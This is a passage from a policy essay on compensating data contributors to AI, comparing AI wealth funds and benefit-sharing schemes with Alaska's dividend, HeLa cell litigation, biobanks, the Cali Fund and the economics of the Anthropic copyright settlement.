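Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of similar states and found that Alaska's dividend had no effect on total employment, although part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. Some people may have cut their hours while the extra spending created jobs for others. Brett Watson, Mouhcine Guettabi and Matthew Reimer found 14% more substance-abuse incidents on the day after the payment, but 8% less property crime over the following weeks. Matthew Berman found that the dividend substantially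 reduced poverty among Indigenous people in rural Alaska. All of these results come from payments of hundreds or thousands of dollars, so they can't be used to predict the effects of a $2.94 payment.

Oil is a poor model for data in several ways. Alaska owns the land under its largest oil fields, and companies agreed to pay royalties before they started pumping. No government owns the world's novels and forum posts, and the people who do own them could reasonably object if the state collected payment for their work and shared it among everyone. Oil has a market price, but nobody knows what a page of training text is worth. Any number of developers can also train on the same text, whereas a barrel of oil can be sold only once. AI companies could avoid a levy by moving their computers, while oil companies have to drill where the oil is.

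Alaska's fund is also large for the state's population. It holds more than $89 billion for about 740,000 people, or roughly $120,000 each. A national fund with the same amount per person would need about $41 trillion.

### Proposals for AI wealth funds

The most detailed plan so far is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on 18 June 2026. His Senate office says in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that AI rests on humanity's shared knowledge and on creative work by tens of millions of people. The bill's summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, adds that developers trained their models on billions of items, including books, songs, photographs and social media conversations.

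The bill would make each large AI company hand over shares equal to half its equity. Sanders called the stock "far more valuable" than the profits, Thomson Reuters reported, and a tax on profits would raise nothing from a company that is losing money. A seven-person commission would manage the shares, vote with them and pay out 5% of their value each year. At the estimated value of $7 trillion, that is $350 billion a year, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million people. But this money is also supposed to help pay for health care, education and housing, so the direct payments could be much smaller.

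Fast-growing companies often pay no dividends, so the fund might have to sell shares to raise the money, and large sales every year could push down the price. The public would share any losses, although the summary says the companies, not the federal government, would bear them. If the fund's value fell by half, so would the most it could pay each person.

Support for a public stake extends well beyond Sanders. Former Trump adviser Steve Bannon also wants the government to take half the equity in AI companies, according to Fortune (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms* reports that Vice President Vance said President Trump supports a public stake, with a preference for "pre-distribution", or giving people assets early, over cash payments. Most of these plans have little to do with training data.

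| Proposal | Main reason given | What people would get |
|---|---|---|
| Newsom's data dividend, 2019 | Data: it has value and belongs to the people it came from | Not specified |
| Sanders's fund, 2026 | Data, and the concentration of wealth and power | Direct payments and public services |
| Newsom's national equity fund, 2026 | Need: job losses and concentrated wealth | A public stake, with support for displaced workers |
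| OpenAI's public wealth fund, 2026 | Sharing economic growth | A stake for every citizen |
| Anthropic's capital accounts, 2026 | Need: sharing growth before jobs disappear | Personal investment accounts, perhaps holding AI shares |
| Tom Steyer's fund for California, 2026 | Taxation and need: sharing AI wealth and helping displaced workers | Cash, education and retraining |

Newsom's change of argument is typical. In 2019 he wanted to pay Californians because the data was theirs. In June 2026 he called for a national fund to support workers displaced by automation, but Broadband Breakfast's *Gavin Newsom Proposes AI Equity Fund with Only a Few Details* (2026) reports that he again left most of the design open. A month earlier, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), he had ordered a study of basic income and of giving every Californian a stake in assets such as shares and bonds. Steyer, who proposed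 his fund while running for governor, would pay for it with a per-token tax on AI, according to Gadget Review's *California Billionaire Wants to Tax AI by the Token*.

AI companies also tend to base their arguments on jobs and growth. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* describes OpenAI's fund as a way to share wealth that would otherwise go to whoever owns the machines. Anthropic (2026) wants to extend existing investment accounts for children to all working-age adults, starting with those whose jobs are most exposed to AI. Anthropic also listed national wealth funds among ideas it had collected, but noted that these were not necessarily its own positions, so the summary of Sanders's bill overstates the case when it says Anthropic proposed them. A company facing copyright suits has a reason to prefer arguments about jobs and growth, because it can offer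 to share its success without conceding that it owes anyone for data.

Even in Sanders's bill, the claim about data barely affects who pays or who benefits. The tax would cover companies that run AI data centres or make advanced robots, whether or not they had trained a model on anyone's work. A developer that licensed every book would give up half its shares, the same as one that pirated them. Americans would qualify for payments even if they had never written anything online, but a Brazilian novelist whose books were in the training data would not. These rules are reasonable for a tax but strange as a way to compensate contributors.

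Critics object to public shareholding for other reasons. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, Schneier and Sanders (2026; Nathan Sanders, not the senator) argue that AI companies expect to gain more from a government that protects its investment than they would lose by giving up stock. They would rather tax energy and have governments build their own AI. The economist Dean Baker thinks a wealth fund is a bad form of industrial policy and worries about the fund's voting shares under Donald Trump. The bill tries to limit this risk by requiring the president to choose commissioners from a list that Congress draws up, with no more than four from one party.

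Public shareholding would also create a conflict between the public and the people whose work trained the models. Nothing in the bill's summary would end anyone's copyright claim, so a novelist could collect the dividend and still sue a company that the public half owned. If that company paid authors another $1.5 billion, the fund would bear about $750 million of the cost, or $2.21 for every American.

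## Benefit-sharing funds and what HeLa cells and biobanks show

A benefit-sharing fund, unlike a data dividend, spends its money on the group that supplied the resource, so someone has to define that group and decide what it needs. Medical researchers have faced this problem for much longer than AI developers. Companies have built profitable products on cells, blood and genetic data from people who were not asked for permission, and patients, tribes and governments have tried several ways to get something in return.

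### Henrietta Lacks's cells

On 5 February 1951, a surgeon at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore cut two small samples from the cervix of Henrietta Lacks, a Black woman who was under anaesthetic for cancer treatment. Her estate alleged that nobody told her and that the samples had nothing to do with her treatment, according to the summary in the US District Court for the District of Maryland's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024). She died that October, aged 31. Other patients' cells had soon died in the laboratory, but hers kept dividing. George Gey, the hospital's head of tissue research, promoted the cells under the name HeLa, and scientists around the world received them for free. Gey told people they came from a woman called Helen Lane.

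Fierce Pharma's *Novartis settles 18-month-old lawsuit from estate of Baltimore woman* reports that doctors in 1951 did not need a patient's permission to take cells, that scientists used HeLa cells to develop the polio vaccine, and that companies and research organisations have obtained thousands of patents using them. Johns Hopkins says it never sold the cells or profited from them. The people who gave the cells away and the people who later made money from them were therefore mostly different people, which is also true of much of the text on the web.

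Lacks's relatives first gained some control over HeLa genome data in 2013. That March, researchers in Germany published the genome of a HeLa cell line without asking the family, even though the genome could reveal health risks that living relatives had inherited. In August, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) reached an agreement with the family that requires scientists to apply for access to the full data. Two relatives joined the panel that reviews applications, and researchers who use the data must acknowledge Lacks in their papers. The family received no money, and the agreement left companies free to keep using the cells.

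Henrietta Lacks's estate sued the laboratory supplier Thermo Fisher in 2021 and settled in August 2023. Just over a week later, it sued Ultragenyx, a company that develops drugs for rare diseases, and in August 2024 it sued the drug makers Novartis and Viatris. Novartis settled in early 2026. Both settlements are confidential, so the public doesn't know what the companies paid or whether they promised anything else. Witte (2026), in *Novartis settles with Henrietta Lacks' estate over use of her cancer cells*, reported in March that the suits against Ultragenyx and Viatris were still active and that the estate's lawyers had indicated more could follow.

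All of these suits rest on unjust enrichment, and the estate has asked for the companies' entire net profits from HeLa cells. Those profits could be small. Ultragenyx had revenue of $363 million in 2022 but lost about twice that much. Pink Sheet's *Ultragenyx Faces Henrietta Lacks Suit Modeled On Action Against Thermo Fisher* notes that the company had no product on the market that relied on the cells when the estate sued. It did have a manufacturing system based on them, which the estate says earned it a $200 million licensing deal. Jensen (2026), in *Ultragenyx, after setbacks, nabs first gene therapy approval*, reported that the company won its first approval for a gene therapy in August 2026. The estate could claim profits from that drug only by showing that they depended on HeLa cells.

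### Suing seventy years late

Maryland allows three years for an unjust enrichment claim, counted from the wrong or from when the victim knew or should have known about it. Any claim over the surgery expired long ago, even if the three years are counted from 2010, when Rebecca Skloot's bestselling book *The Immortal Life of Henrietta Lacks* had made the story famous. The estate therefore sued companies over their continuing use of the cells rather than over how the hospital got them. In a brief supporting the estate, the Lawyers' Committee (2023), a civil rights group, argued that Ultragenyx causes a new injury each time it profits from the cells without the estate's consent. If a court accepts this, the estate can always claim for recent sales, however old the original wrong is.

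No court has accepted it yet. Judge Deborah Boardman let the Ultragenyx case continue in May 2024 without deciding when the claim arose. She relied on a Maryland law that stops an out-of-state company from using the time limit as a defence if it should have registered to do business in the state and didn't. Ultragenyx had not registered, and the estate had plausibly alleged that it should have. A competitor that had registered could still get such a case dismissed as too late. Law360's *Henrietta Lacks Family Still Seeks Justice For Immortal Cells* (2024) reported that the next stage of the litigation could determine whether the family had sued too late.

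Boardman rejected two other arguments that AI developers might try. Ultragenyx said its gains were too remote from what the doctors did in 1951, but she found no such limit in Maryland law. Ultragenyx also said the estate had to show that the company was not a good-faith purchaser, meaning someone who paid a fair price without knowing of anyone else's claim. She said the defendant must prove that it was one, and that the estate had in any case alleged that Ultragenyx knew where the cells came from. A developer that bought a scraped data set would have the same difficulty if it knew how the seller had obtained the data.

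Time limits also affect claims over early AI models. An American copyright owner normally has three years to sue, and each new infringement starts a new three-year period. Suppose a developer trained a model on an author's book in 2020 and was still selling the model in 2025. If the author sued in 2026, it would be too late to claim for the copying in 2020, unless the court counted from the date the author discovered it. If the court didn't, the author would have to show that selling the model was a new infringement, which depends on the unsettled question of whether the model's parameters contain a copy of the book. An unjust enrichment claim over continuing sales would avoid that question, but federal copyright law often preempts such claims.

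### Patients who lost

Courts had already heard several claims from people whose tissue proved valuable, and mostly rejected them. John Moore had his spleen removed at the University of California, Los Angeles, in 1976 as treatment for leukaemia. For years afterwards, his doctor asked him to return and give more samples, without telling him that the university was developing a cell line from his cells, which it then patented. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), the California Supreme Court held that Moore had no property right in the cells that would entitle him to a share of the profits. He could sue his doctor for hiding a financial interest in the research, but that claim did not extend to every company that later used the cell line.

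In Moore v. Regents of the University of California, the judges worried that if patients owned their cells, researchers would have to investigate the history of every sample they received. AI developers make a similar argument about licensing material from the web. The argument is more persuasive from a university laboratory with a freezer of old samples than from a company that can spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing.

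In *Greenberg v. Miami Children's Hospital* (2003), the donors had done far more for the research than Moore had. Parents of children with Canavan disease, a fatal inherited brain disorder, recruited a researcher, gave him tissue and money, and helped him find other families. He identified the gene, and the hospital patented it and charged for tests. The parents had expected the test to be cheap and widely available. A federal judge in Florida held that they did not own the tissue or the research results, but let their unjust enrichment claim proceed. Under the settlement that followed, the hospital could still charge for tests, and scientists looking for a cure could use the gene for free. The Lacks estate's lawyers probably had this history in mind when they chose unjust enrichment as their only claim.

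*Washington University v. Catalona* concerned control of donated samples rather than money. William Catalona, a prostate surgeon who had collected many patients' samples, moved to another university in 2003 and wanted to take the samples with him. About 6,000 patients signed letters asking for their samples to go with him. The courts ruled in 2006 and 2007 that the patients had given the samples to Washington University. Patients could stop taking part in the research, but they could not choose who held the samples they had already donated.

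People who post on forums are in a similar position. In 2024, after the programming site Stack Overflow made a deal with OpenAI, some users tried to delete or deface their own answers in protest. The site restored the answers and suspended some accounts. The users had kept their copyright, but it did not let them withdraw the answers because they had given the site a permanent licence.

### The Havasupai settlement

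The Havasupai, a tribe of several hundred people who live at the bottom of the Grand Canyon, have a high rate of diabetes. In the early 1990s, Arizona State University researchers collected blood from members who understood that it was for diabetes research. Scientists later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's ancient migration from Asia, which contradicted the tribe's own account of its origins. A member found out in 2003 at a student's presentation at the university, and the tribe sued.

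The case settled in April 2010. The university paid 41 members of the tribe $700,000 in total, or about $17,000 each. It also apologised, returned the remaining blood samples and promised other help, including scholarships. The tribe got more than the donors in the other cases because the settlement dealt with several complaints. Returning the samples was a real remedy that money alone would not have provided, since scientists who wanted to study them again would have to ask the tribe. It did not undo the papers already published, just as deleting a data set does not change a model already trained on it.

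### Funds and agreements made in advance

A lawsuit helps only people who can afford one and have a claim a judge will recognise. In 2000, the ethics committee of the Human Genome Organisation, an international association of geneticists, suggested that companies profiting from human genetic research give 1% to 3% of their annual net profit to health care or humanitarian work. People would benefit whether or not their own sample had led to a product. But the organisation had no power over companies, and the suggestion never became an industry rule.

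The patients' group PXE International required scientists to agree to share any ownership and profits before it gave them samples. Sharon and Patrick Terry founded the group in 1995, after their two children were diagnosed with pseudoxanthoma elasticum, an inherited disease that can damage sight, and collected blood and tissue from affected families. When researchers found the gene in 2000, Sharon Terry was named as an inventor on the patent application, and the group gained control over licences for testing. The Canavan families had contributed in similar ways but without such a contract. In 2013, the US Supreme Court reduced the financial value of shares like this by ruling that nobody can patent a naturally occurring gene merely by isolating it. The PXE families' influence over research did not depend on the patent, because they still held the samples.

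Biobanks, which store samples and health records from many people, rarely pay individual donors. Some give donors information instead. Estonia's biobank holds samples from about a fifth of the country's adults and offers them personal reports on their genetic health risks. In 2000, Iceland gave the company deCODE a licence to build a database of the whole population's health records in return for a yearly fee and a share of profits. deCODE never completed the database, partly because of privacy objections. It filed for bankruptcy in 2009 without having made a profit, so Iceland's share was worth nothing.

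Some of the people involved have also received charity. Skloot used part of the income from her book to start the Henrietta Lacks Foundation, which gives grants to people whose bodies scientists used without consent, and to their families. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, whose scientists work with HeLa cells, gave the foundation a six-figure sum in 2020. Such gifts can help with school fees or medical bills, but the donor decides whether to give and how much.

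South Africa's rooibos tea industry shows that a benefit-sharing fund can collect money when the law requires payment. The San and Khoi peoples knew about the plant long before commercial farmers grew it. South African law requires companies that use such traditional knowledge to share the benefits. Under a 2019 agreement, tea processors pay 1.5% of the price farmers receive. In 2022, trusts run for the two peoples received a first payment of about 12 million rand (roughly $700,000). The industry had resisted for years, but the fund had to collect from only a few large processors, which could not legally refuse.

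### The Cali Fund

The Cali Fund, the most ambitious fund of this kind, has raised hardly any money. In 2024, 196 governments agreed to set it up to collect voluntary payments from companies that use the genetic sequences of plants, animals and microbes to develop drugs, cosmetics and seeds. Scientists publish these sequences in free online databases. Countries can demand a share of the benefits when a company collects a plant within their borders, but few rules apply when a company downloads the plant's genetic sequence. The fund is a close precedent for AI because genetic sequences, like training data, are information that anyone can copy, gathered from so many sources that nobody can trace each one's contribution.

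The CBD Secretariat's *Unlocking innovative potential and sharing value* (2026), a guide from the office that runs the UN biodiversity convention, explains who should pay. It lists sectors such as pharmaceuticals, cosmetics and plant breeding, along with AI services that use genetic sequences. Only large companies are expected to contribute, which means those that meet two of three thresholds on average over three years: $20 million in assets, $50 million in annual revenue and $5 million in annual profit. Public databases and universities are exempt. A company can choose between paying 1% of its profit and 0.1% of its revenue, so the least it can pay is

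c = min(max(0.01 × P, 0), 0.001 × R)

where P is its annual profit and R its annual revenue. The two rates are equal when profit is 10% of revenue. A company with revenue of $1 billion and profit of $50 million would choose to pay $500,000, based on its profit. If its profit were $200 million, it would choose the revenue rate and pay $1 million. A company that makes a loss need pay nothing.

At least half of the money should go to Indigenous peoples and local communities, which can choose their own organisations to receive it. The rest is mainly for conservation in developing countries. A committee of governments, Indigenous representatives, civil society groups and companies oversees the fund.

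The Cali Fund opened in February 2025 and received its first contribution, $1,000, nine months later. It came from TierraViva AI, a British start-up that uses AI to support conservation. *'Cali Fund' aiming to raise billions for nature receives first donation* (Chandrasekhar and Dwyer, 2025) reports that the company was too small to be expected to pay but hoped to encourage others. Ginkgo Bioworks, a much larger American company, had pledged money first but had not paid any. According to the MPTF Office's *Consolidated Annual Financial Report 2025* (2026), by the end of its first year the fund had one contributor, had earned $7 in interest and had been charged a $10 administration fee.

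The UN biodiversity fund had received $7,085 from three companies by 20 October 2026, and two more had pledged $3,571, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026). The UN had hoped for $1 billion to $10 billion a year. At 0.1% of revenue, raising even $1 billion would require payments from companies with combined revenue of $1 trillion.

Companies give several reasons for not paying. No country has passed a law that rewards contributions, according to an adviser quoted by The Straits Times, so a company that pays gets little advantage over competitors that don't. Some want to know how the fund will spend the money. A company that pays the full rate receives a certificate saying it is not expected to share more money under the scheme that year, but national governments might not recognise it and could charge the company again. *How Big Pharma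 Tried to Weaken the Rules* (Sherrington and Healy, 2026) found that the drug industry's international federation had called the rates "commercially unrealistic" and wanted companies to choose their own. The federation also wanted a guarantee that payments would replace any required by law.

Fear of paying twice is reasonable, but it is a less convincing reason to pay nothing, because a company could have made a small first payment while governments worked out the details. The legal scholar Siva Thambisetty told Chandrasekhar and Dwyer that the industry's complaints would be more credible if its trade organisations encouraged large companies to start contributing.

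Trust is also a problem among governments. At a meeting in Nairobi in August 2026, many developing countries complained that officials had not been transparent in setting up the fund, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 12 August 2026* (2026). Two months later, at the convention's main summit in Armenia, countries approved all the major texts, according to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026). The president's draft decision on the fund, CBD's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, keeps payments voluntary and the suggested rates unchanged. It also includes a request for countries to say what "direct and indirect use" of genetic sequences should mean, so two years after creating the fund they had not settled who counts as a user.

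The official guide had promised a formula for sharing out the money in 2026, but the draft postpones it until the next summit, in 2028. Until then, the committee could make payments only if the fund reached $150 million, using an interim formula in the draft. For the half that goes to countries, that formula would divide 20% equally, 10% according to income per person and 70% according to each country's importance for biodiversity. This avoids tracing any particular sequence to its source, and an AI fund could use a similar method. The fund's small total shows that companies rarely volunteer to pay for something they already get for free, but Juliette Landry, of the think tank IDDRI, told The Straits Times that it is not enough on its own to show that the fund has failed.

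### How far the comparison with AI holds

| | HeLa cells | Havasupai blood | Genetic sequences | AI training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | One woman | Members of one tribe | Living things in almost every country | Millions of people or more |
| How users got it | From a patient under anaesthetic, without asking | With consent for a narrower purpose | From public databases | Mostly from public websites, some from pirate libraries |
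| Whether the source can withdraw it | No, laboratories everywhere have copies | Yes, the unused samples | Not the published data, but countries can restrict new samples | Not from finished models, but owners can restrict new data |
| Who could receive the money | Her estate | The tribe and its members | Governments and Indigenous organisations | Writers' groups and some online communities |

The HeLa case is a poor guide to paying individual contributors to AI. Every HeLa cell descends from one woman, so her estate can plausibly ask for all the profits the cells made possible. If every author in a training set asked for all of a developer's profits, the claims would total millions of times those profits. Removing one author's books would also hardly change the model. The case is more useful for thinking about contributors as a group, because a developer could not have built its model without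 the group's work.

Lacks was also treated worse than most contributors. A surgeon cut tissue from her body while she was unconscious, and the hospital kept the origin of the cells quiet, whereas a novelist published a book because they wanted people to read it. Yet the novelist has more legal protection than Moore, who did not own the cells from his own spleen, because a novelist who has kept the copyright owns the novel and can sue over unauthorised copies. Lacks's experience is closer to that of someone whose medical records, face or voice a developer used, since that person may never have chosen to publish anything and has no copyright to rely on.

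Cells and text can both be copied without using up the original. Free distribution of HeLa cells helped scientists make discoveries that no single owner would have planned, and charging for every use in the 1950s might have delayed some of them. This is a reason to collect money from profitable products instead of from research, as the Cali Fund tries to do, but it doesn't justify exempting a company that already earns billions.

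Being able to withhold something seems to have mattered more than having a strong moral case. PXE International could refuse to supply samples, so it got a contract. The Havasupai had a lawsuit that the university wanted to end, and the university still had samples to return. The countries behind the Cali Fund can't withdraw sequences that are already public, and companies have mostly ignored the fund. People whose data trained AI models can't withdraw it from past training either, so they have similarly little leverage unless the developer also wants new data from them or faces a legal claim that it could lose.

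The comparison is weakest when there is no community to receive the money. The Havasupai had a tribal council before the researchers arrived, whereas people whose photographs happen to be in the same data set have nothing else in common and no way of choosing a representative. But some contributors to AI do belong to communities. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected hundreds of hours of Māori speech from volunteers to build speech recognition for the language. It refused to hand the recordings to large technology companies and wrote a licence requiring any benefits to go back to Māori people. A developer that had already trained on Māori recordings would at least know whom to approach. Writers' unions, the volunteers who edit Wikipedia and the users of long-running forums could also choose representatives, though there would be more argument over who belongs.

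### Rules for an AI fund

An AI fund would therefore work best as several smaller funds for groups that can govern themselves, with a general fund for everyone else. It would mainly help people who have no copyright claim or one too small to pursue. Publishers and well-known authors would do better with licences or lawsuits.

Companies should pay a share of revenue, with no option to pay a share of profit instead. Under the Cali Fund's formula, Anthropic could have paid nothing for the third quarter of 2026, when it made an operating loss. A charge of 0.1% of revenue would have come to $17 million for that quarter, or about $81 million a year at its sales rate by the end of October. Even a competitor with a 2% profit margin would lose only a twentieth of its profit. The charge should apply to current sales of any model trained on public data, whenever the company trained it, so that nobody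 has to work out what an old model earned. A revenue threshold of perhaps $100 million would exempt universities and start-ups.

The people the money is for should control how it is spent. Companies have seats on the Cali Fund's committee, which may reassure them but also gives them a say over money they owe. In an AI fund, companies could inspect the accounts without voting on grants. David Winickoff, a legal scholar, and Richard Winickoff, a physician, suggested in 2003 that biobanks become charitable trusts, in which trustees have a legal duty to use the samples for an agreed purpose. Trustees of an AI fund could have the same duty towards contributors, who could then sue them for neglecting it. The fund should also decide how to divide the money before it collects any, since companies have used the lack of clear rules as a reason to wait.

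Splitting $81 million among 340 million Americans would give each person about 24 cents, so the fund should pay for things that contributors can share. It could give grants to writers and illustrators, cover the running costs of public forums, or record languages with few speakers. It could also pay for lawyers to help people whose faces or voices are in the training data get fake images taken down. Credits for a developer's own chatbot should not count as payment, because they cost the company little and help it find customers.

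The Cali Fund's record suggests that a voluntary AI fund would stay almost empty. Legislators could make payment a condition of selling AI services in their country and have the tax authority collect it, with interest on late payments. This should be easier to enforce than a charge on every company that uses genetic data, because a few large developers sell most AI services. A company that pays should get a certificate that other countries recognise, so that it doesn't pay twice on the same revenue. The certificate should not cancel anyone's copyright claim, or the fund would become a cheap way to avoid lawsuits.

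If legislators won't act, governments can refuse to buy AI services from companies that have not paid. The fund should also publish what each company would owe under the formula next to what it has paid.

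## Whether payment changes what developers and creators do

Making developers pay for past training might discourage them from taking data without permission next time. It might also encourage writers and artists to keep producing work. A payment can have either effect without the other, and some payments have neither.

### When taking the data is cheaper

A developer that cares only about money will take data without a licence if

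p × D < F + T

Here p is the chance that the developer will later have to pay, D is the amount it would pay, F is the licence fee, and T is what it would lose by waiting for a licence.

In a hypothetical case, a developer wants 500,000 books. Licences at $2,000 a book would cost $1 billion, and negotiating them would delay its next model by six months, costing another $500 million. If the developer uses the books without licences and sees a 30% chance of having to pay $1.5 billion later, its expected payment is $450 million, far less than the $1.5 billion cost of licensing. At those odds, the later payment would have to exceed $5 billion to make licensing cheaper. A payment of $1.5 billion would affect the decision only if the developer were certain it would have to pay.

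Developers also benefit from the delay between obtaining data and paying for it. Anthropic dated its pirate downloads to 2021 and 2022, according to PayAuthors' *Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic tell investors the AI copyright claims are* (2026), but owed authors nothing until September 2025. A company that can earn 20% a year on its money needs only about $720 million today to cover a $1.5 billion bill due in four years.

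A young company can't lose more than it has. Anthropic raised $124 million in its first funding round in 2021. A possible bill of $1.5 billion would hardly deter a company of that size more than one of $150 million, since either would bankrupt it.

The settlement may still have raised other developers' estimates of p. Before 2025, they could reasonably doubt that authors would ever get hundreds of thousands of claims into a single trial. The formula also leaves out bad publicity and conscience, which will lead some developers to buy licences even when taking the data is cheaper.

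### How large $1.5 billion is

The payment looks very different relative to Anthropic's finances in 2025 than to those in 2026. The revenue figures below come from Franzen (2026), *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*. The March 2025 valuation comes from BestHub's *Anthropic Files Confidential IPO Prospectus, Targeting a Trillion‑Dollar Valuation*, and the May 2026 valuation from NPR's *AI giant Anthropic prepares to sell stock to the public* (2026). The September 2025 valuation comes from a funding round Anthropic announced about a week after agreeing to settle.

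| Measure of Anthropic's size | Amount | $1.5 billion as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, first half of 2025 | $1.16 billion | 129% |
| Valuation, March 2025 | $61.5 billion | 2.4% |
| Valuation, September 2025 | $183 billion | 0.8% |
| Revenue, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | 9% |
| Valuation, May 2026 | $965 billion | 0.16% |

Anthropic's revenue was running at $4 billion a year in July 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. At that rate, the settlement cost about four and a half months of revenue. The company's November 2026 public offering was worth $81.3 billion, about 54 times the settlement, according to Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026).

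*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's cash flow for the first half of 2026 at $3.9 billion and its money on hand at $131 billion, which suggests that it could afford to pay. The company reported a net loss of $80.7 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*), but Mowshowitz attributes this to an accounting change in the value of its notes as its shares rose.

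The deterrence formula includes a company's growth, because a delay costs more when there are more sales to lose, but not its wealth. Suppose a developer loses all its profit during a delay, and that profit is 15% of revenue. At Anthropic's sales in the third quarter of 2025, avoiding an otherwise certain payment of $1.5 billion would have justified a delay of about 21 months. At its sales in October 2026, it would justify about six weeks. These figures overstate the cost of waiting, since a developer can keep selling its old model in the meantime, but the same payment is a much weaker deterrent than it was a year earlier.

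### Why the settlement favours scanning over licensing

Anthropic paid for piracy, not for training, so a developer can avoid a similar payment simply if it stops pirating works. The cheapest alternative is to buy a copy of each one and scan it.

If a second-hand book costs $20 and scanning it costs another $10, buying is cheaper than piracy once the chance of having to pay $3,000 a book exceeds 1%. A licence at HarperCollins's price of $5,000 a book would cost more than piracy even if the developer were certain to pay the $3,000. Buying and scanning the 482,460 books in the settlement would cost about $14 million, while licensing them would cost about $2.4 billion.

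An author gets one ordinary royalty when a developer buys a new copy of their book, and nothing when it buys a second-hand copy. A settlement over piracy can therefore strongly deter piracy but do almost nothing for authors who want to sell licences.

Licensing becomes attractive only if the developer fears that a court will require permission for the act of training. If the developer expected damages of $30,000 a book, a 17% chance of losing would make the $5,000 licence cheaper than scanning without one. At $750 a book, scanning would be cheaper even if the developer expected to lose. Future fair use rulings will probably influence licensing more than the settlement did.

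Scanning also works only for material sold in physical copies. Developers can't buy copies of future forum posts to scan, and a newspaper can put its articles behind a paywall with terms that forbid training. Developers therefore have more reason to license this material, whatever happens with pirated books.

### What developers have done

Developers have signed many more licences since the lawsuits began. At a February 2026 panel co-sponsored by the Copyright Alliance, the economist Michael D. Smith said the number had grown from a handful in early 2023 to hundreds, according to the National Press Foundation's *Navigating Copyright and the Future of Media in the Age of AI* (2026). The law professor Jonathan Barnett argued there that developers would not sign such deals if they were confident of winning in court. That inference goes too far, because a developer that expects to win nine cases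 out of ten may still pay to avoid losing the tenth, and many of the deals also buy access to material that is hard to get in other ways.

Anthropic has changed how it gets books, but it began doing so before the authors sued and the case settled. According to Judge Alsup's ruling, the company hired the former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project in February 2024, six months before the lawsuit. He contacted publishers about licences, let those conversations lapse, and bought printed books in bulk. PayAuthors reports that in its October 2026 filing for investors, Anthropic listed its sources as public internet data, licensed data, synthetic data (text that models generate) and book scanning. The list did not include any pirate library.

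Other companies also wrote more openly about copyright in their filings from the same month than in earlier ones. Alphabet, which owns Google, said in its previous annual report that it "may" face claims over AI training. It now says it faces such claims and will continue to, although it has set no money aside for them. Microsoft warns that it may have to pay damages or sign licences that require royalties, and adds that it knows little about the training data of models it gets from other companies. Meta says damages for each work could add up to a substantial sum.

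These statements are only weak evidence of changed behaviour, because companies must warn investors about serious risks whether or not they plan to reduce them. Anthropic's filing still defends both acquiring and using training data as fair use (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data*).

None of this evidence isolates the effect of the $1.5 billion settlement. Licensing was already growing two years before it. Barnett traces part of the change to a 2023 Supreme Court decision about Andy Warhol's portraits of Prince, which put more weight on market harm. Developers have also become far richer, websites have blocked more crawlers, and chatbots now need fresh articles to look up. Every developer learned of the settlement at the same time, so there is no unaffected group for comparison. A better test might compare books that qualified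 for the settlement with similar books whose publishers registered them too late. If developers licensed the qualifying books much more often afterwards, the threat of statutory damages would be a likely reason.

### Deleting the model

A court or regulator that wants a stronger deterrent can order the developer to delete its model. The Federal Trade Commission has done this several times since the Everalbum settlement in 2021. In 2022 the company formerly called Weight Watchers agreed to pay $1.5 million and delete algorithms built with data it had collected from children without their parents' consent. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete facial recognition models and stop using the technology for five years.

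The more a developer earns from a model, the more it loses if ordered to delete it. Suppose a developer earns $1 billion a month from a model and would need four months and $500 million to train a replacement. A deletion order would cost it $4.5 billion, so a 10% chance of such an order would deter it as much as a 30% chance of paying $1.5 billion.

The threat has to be believable, though, and judges have good reasons to hesitate. Deleting a leading model would harm millions of users. American copyright law also lets courts order the destruction of infringing copies and the equipment for making them, but not of every product that benefited from infringement, so a court would have to accept that the model contains an infringing copy. *The New York Times* asked for such destruction when it sued OpenAI in 2023.

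Deletion can also come too late. Developers replace their main models every few months, so an order issued five years after training may delete a model that almost nobody uses. The developer may already have trained newer models on the old model's answers.

Contributors receive no money from a deletion order, but the threat of one can increase what they get in a settlement. In the example above, a developer facing certain deletion would pay almost $4.5 billion to keep its model, even if the books used to train it were worth far less. That gives contributors bargaining power out of proportion to what they contributed. Judges could reduce the problem by reserving deletion for developers that deliberately broke the law, or for small models trained mostly on the disputed data, where deletion destroys little that belongs to anyone else.

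### Whether large payments protect rich companies

A bill of $1.5 billion is about 1% of the money Anthropic has on hand, but it would bankrupt nearly any start-up. A start-up may not even be able to afford to defend a case. ROSS Intelligence shut down in January 2021, years before any court ruled against it, because it could not raise money while Thomson Reuters was suing it.

Large payments therefore protect incumbents to some extent, especially if the law charges every developer a high fixed fee. A charge based on revenue is much easier for a small company to bear. Buying and scanning is also affordable for a well-funded start-up, so a penalty that applies only to piracy need not keep newcomers out.

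Charging developers only for future training would protect incumbents more than charging for past training too. Incumbents would keep models trained on free data and could use them to generate new training text, while newcomers would have to pay for all their training data. A retroactive charge would reduce that advantage. This is one of the better arguments for charging for past training, and it doesn't depend on whether the payment helps creators.

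### Paying for works that already exist

Peukert (2025) argues in *The economics of copyright and AI* that payment should support new works. Peukert, an economist at the University of Lausanne, wrote the study for the European Parliament in December 2025. Paying for works that already exist adds nothing to the data available for training, but the prospect of payment may influence whether a novelist starts another book.

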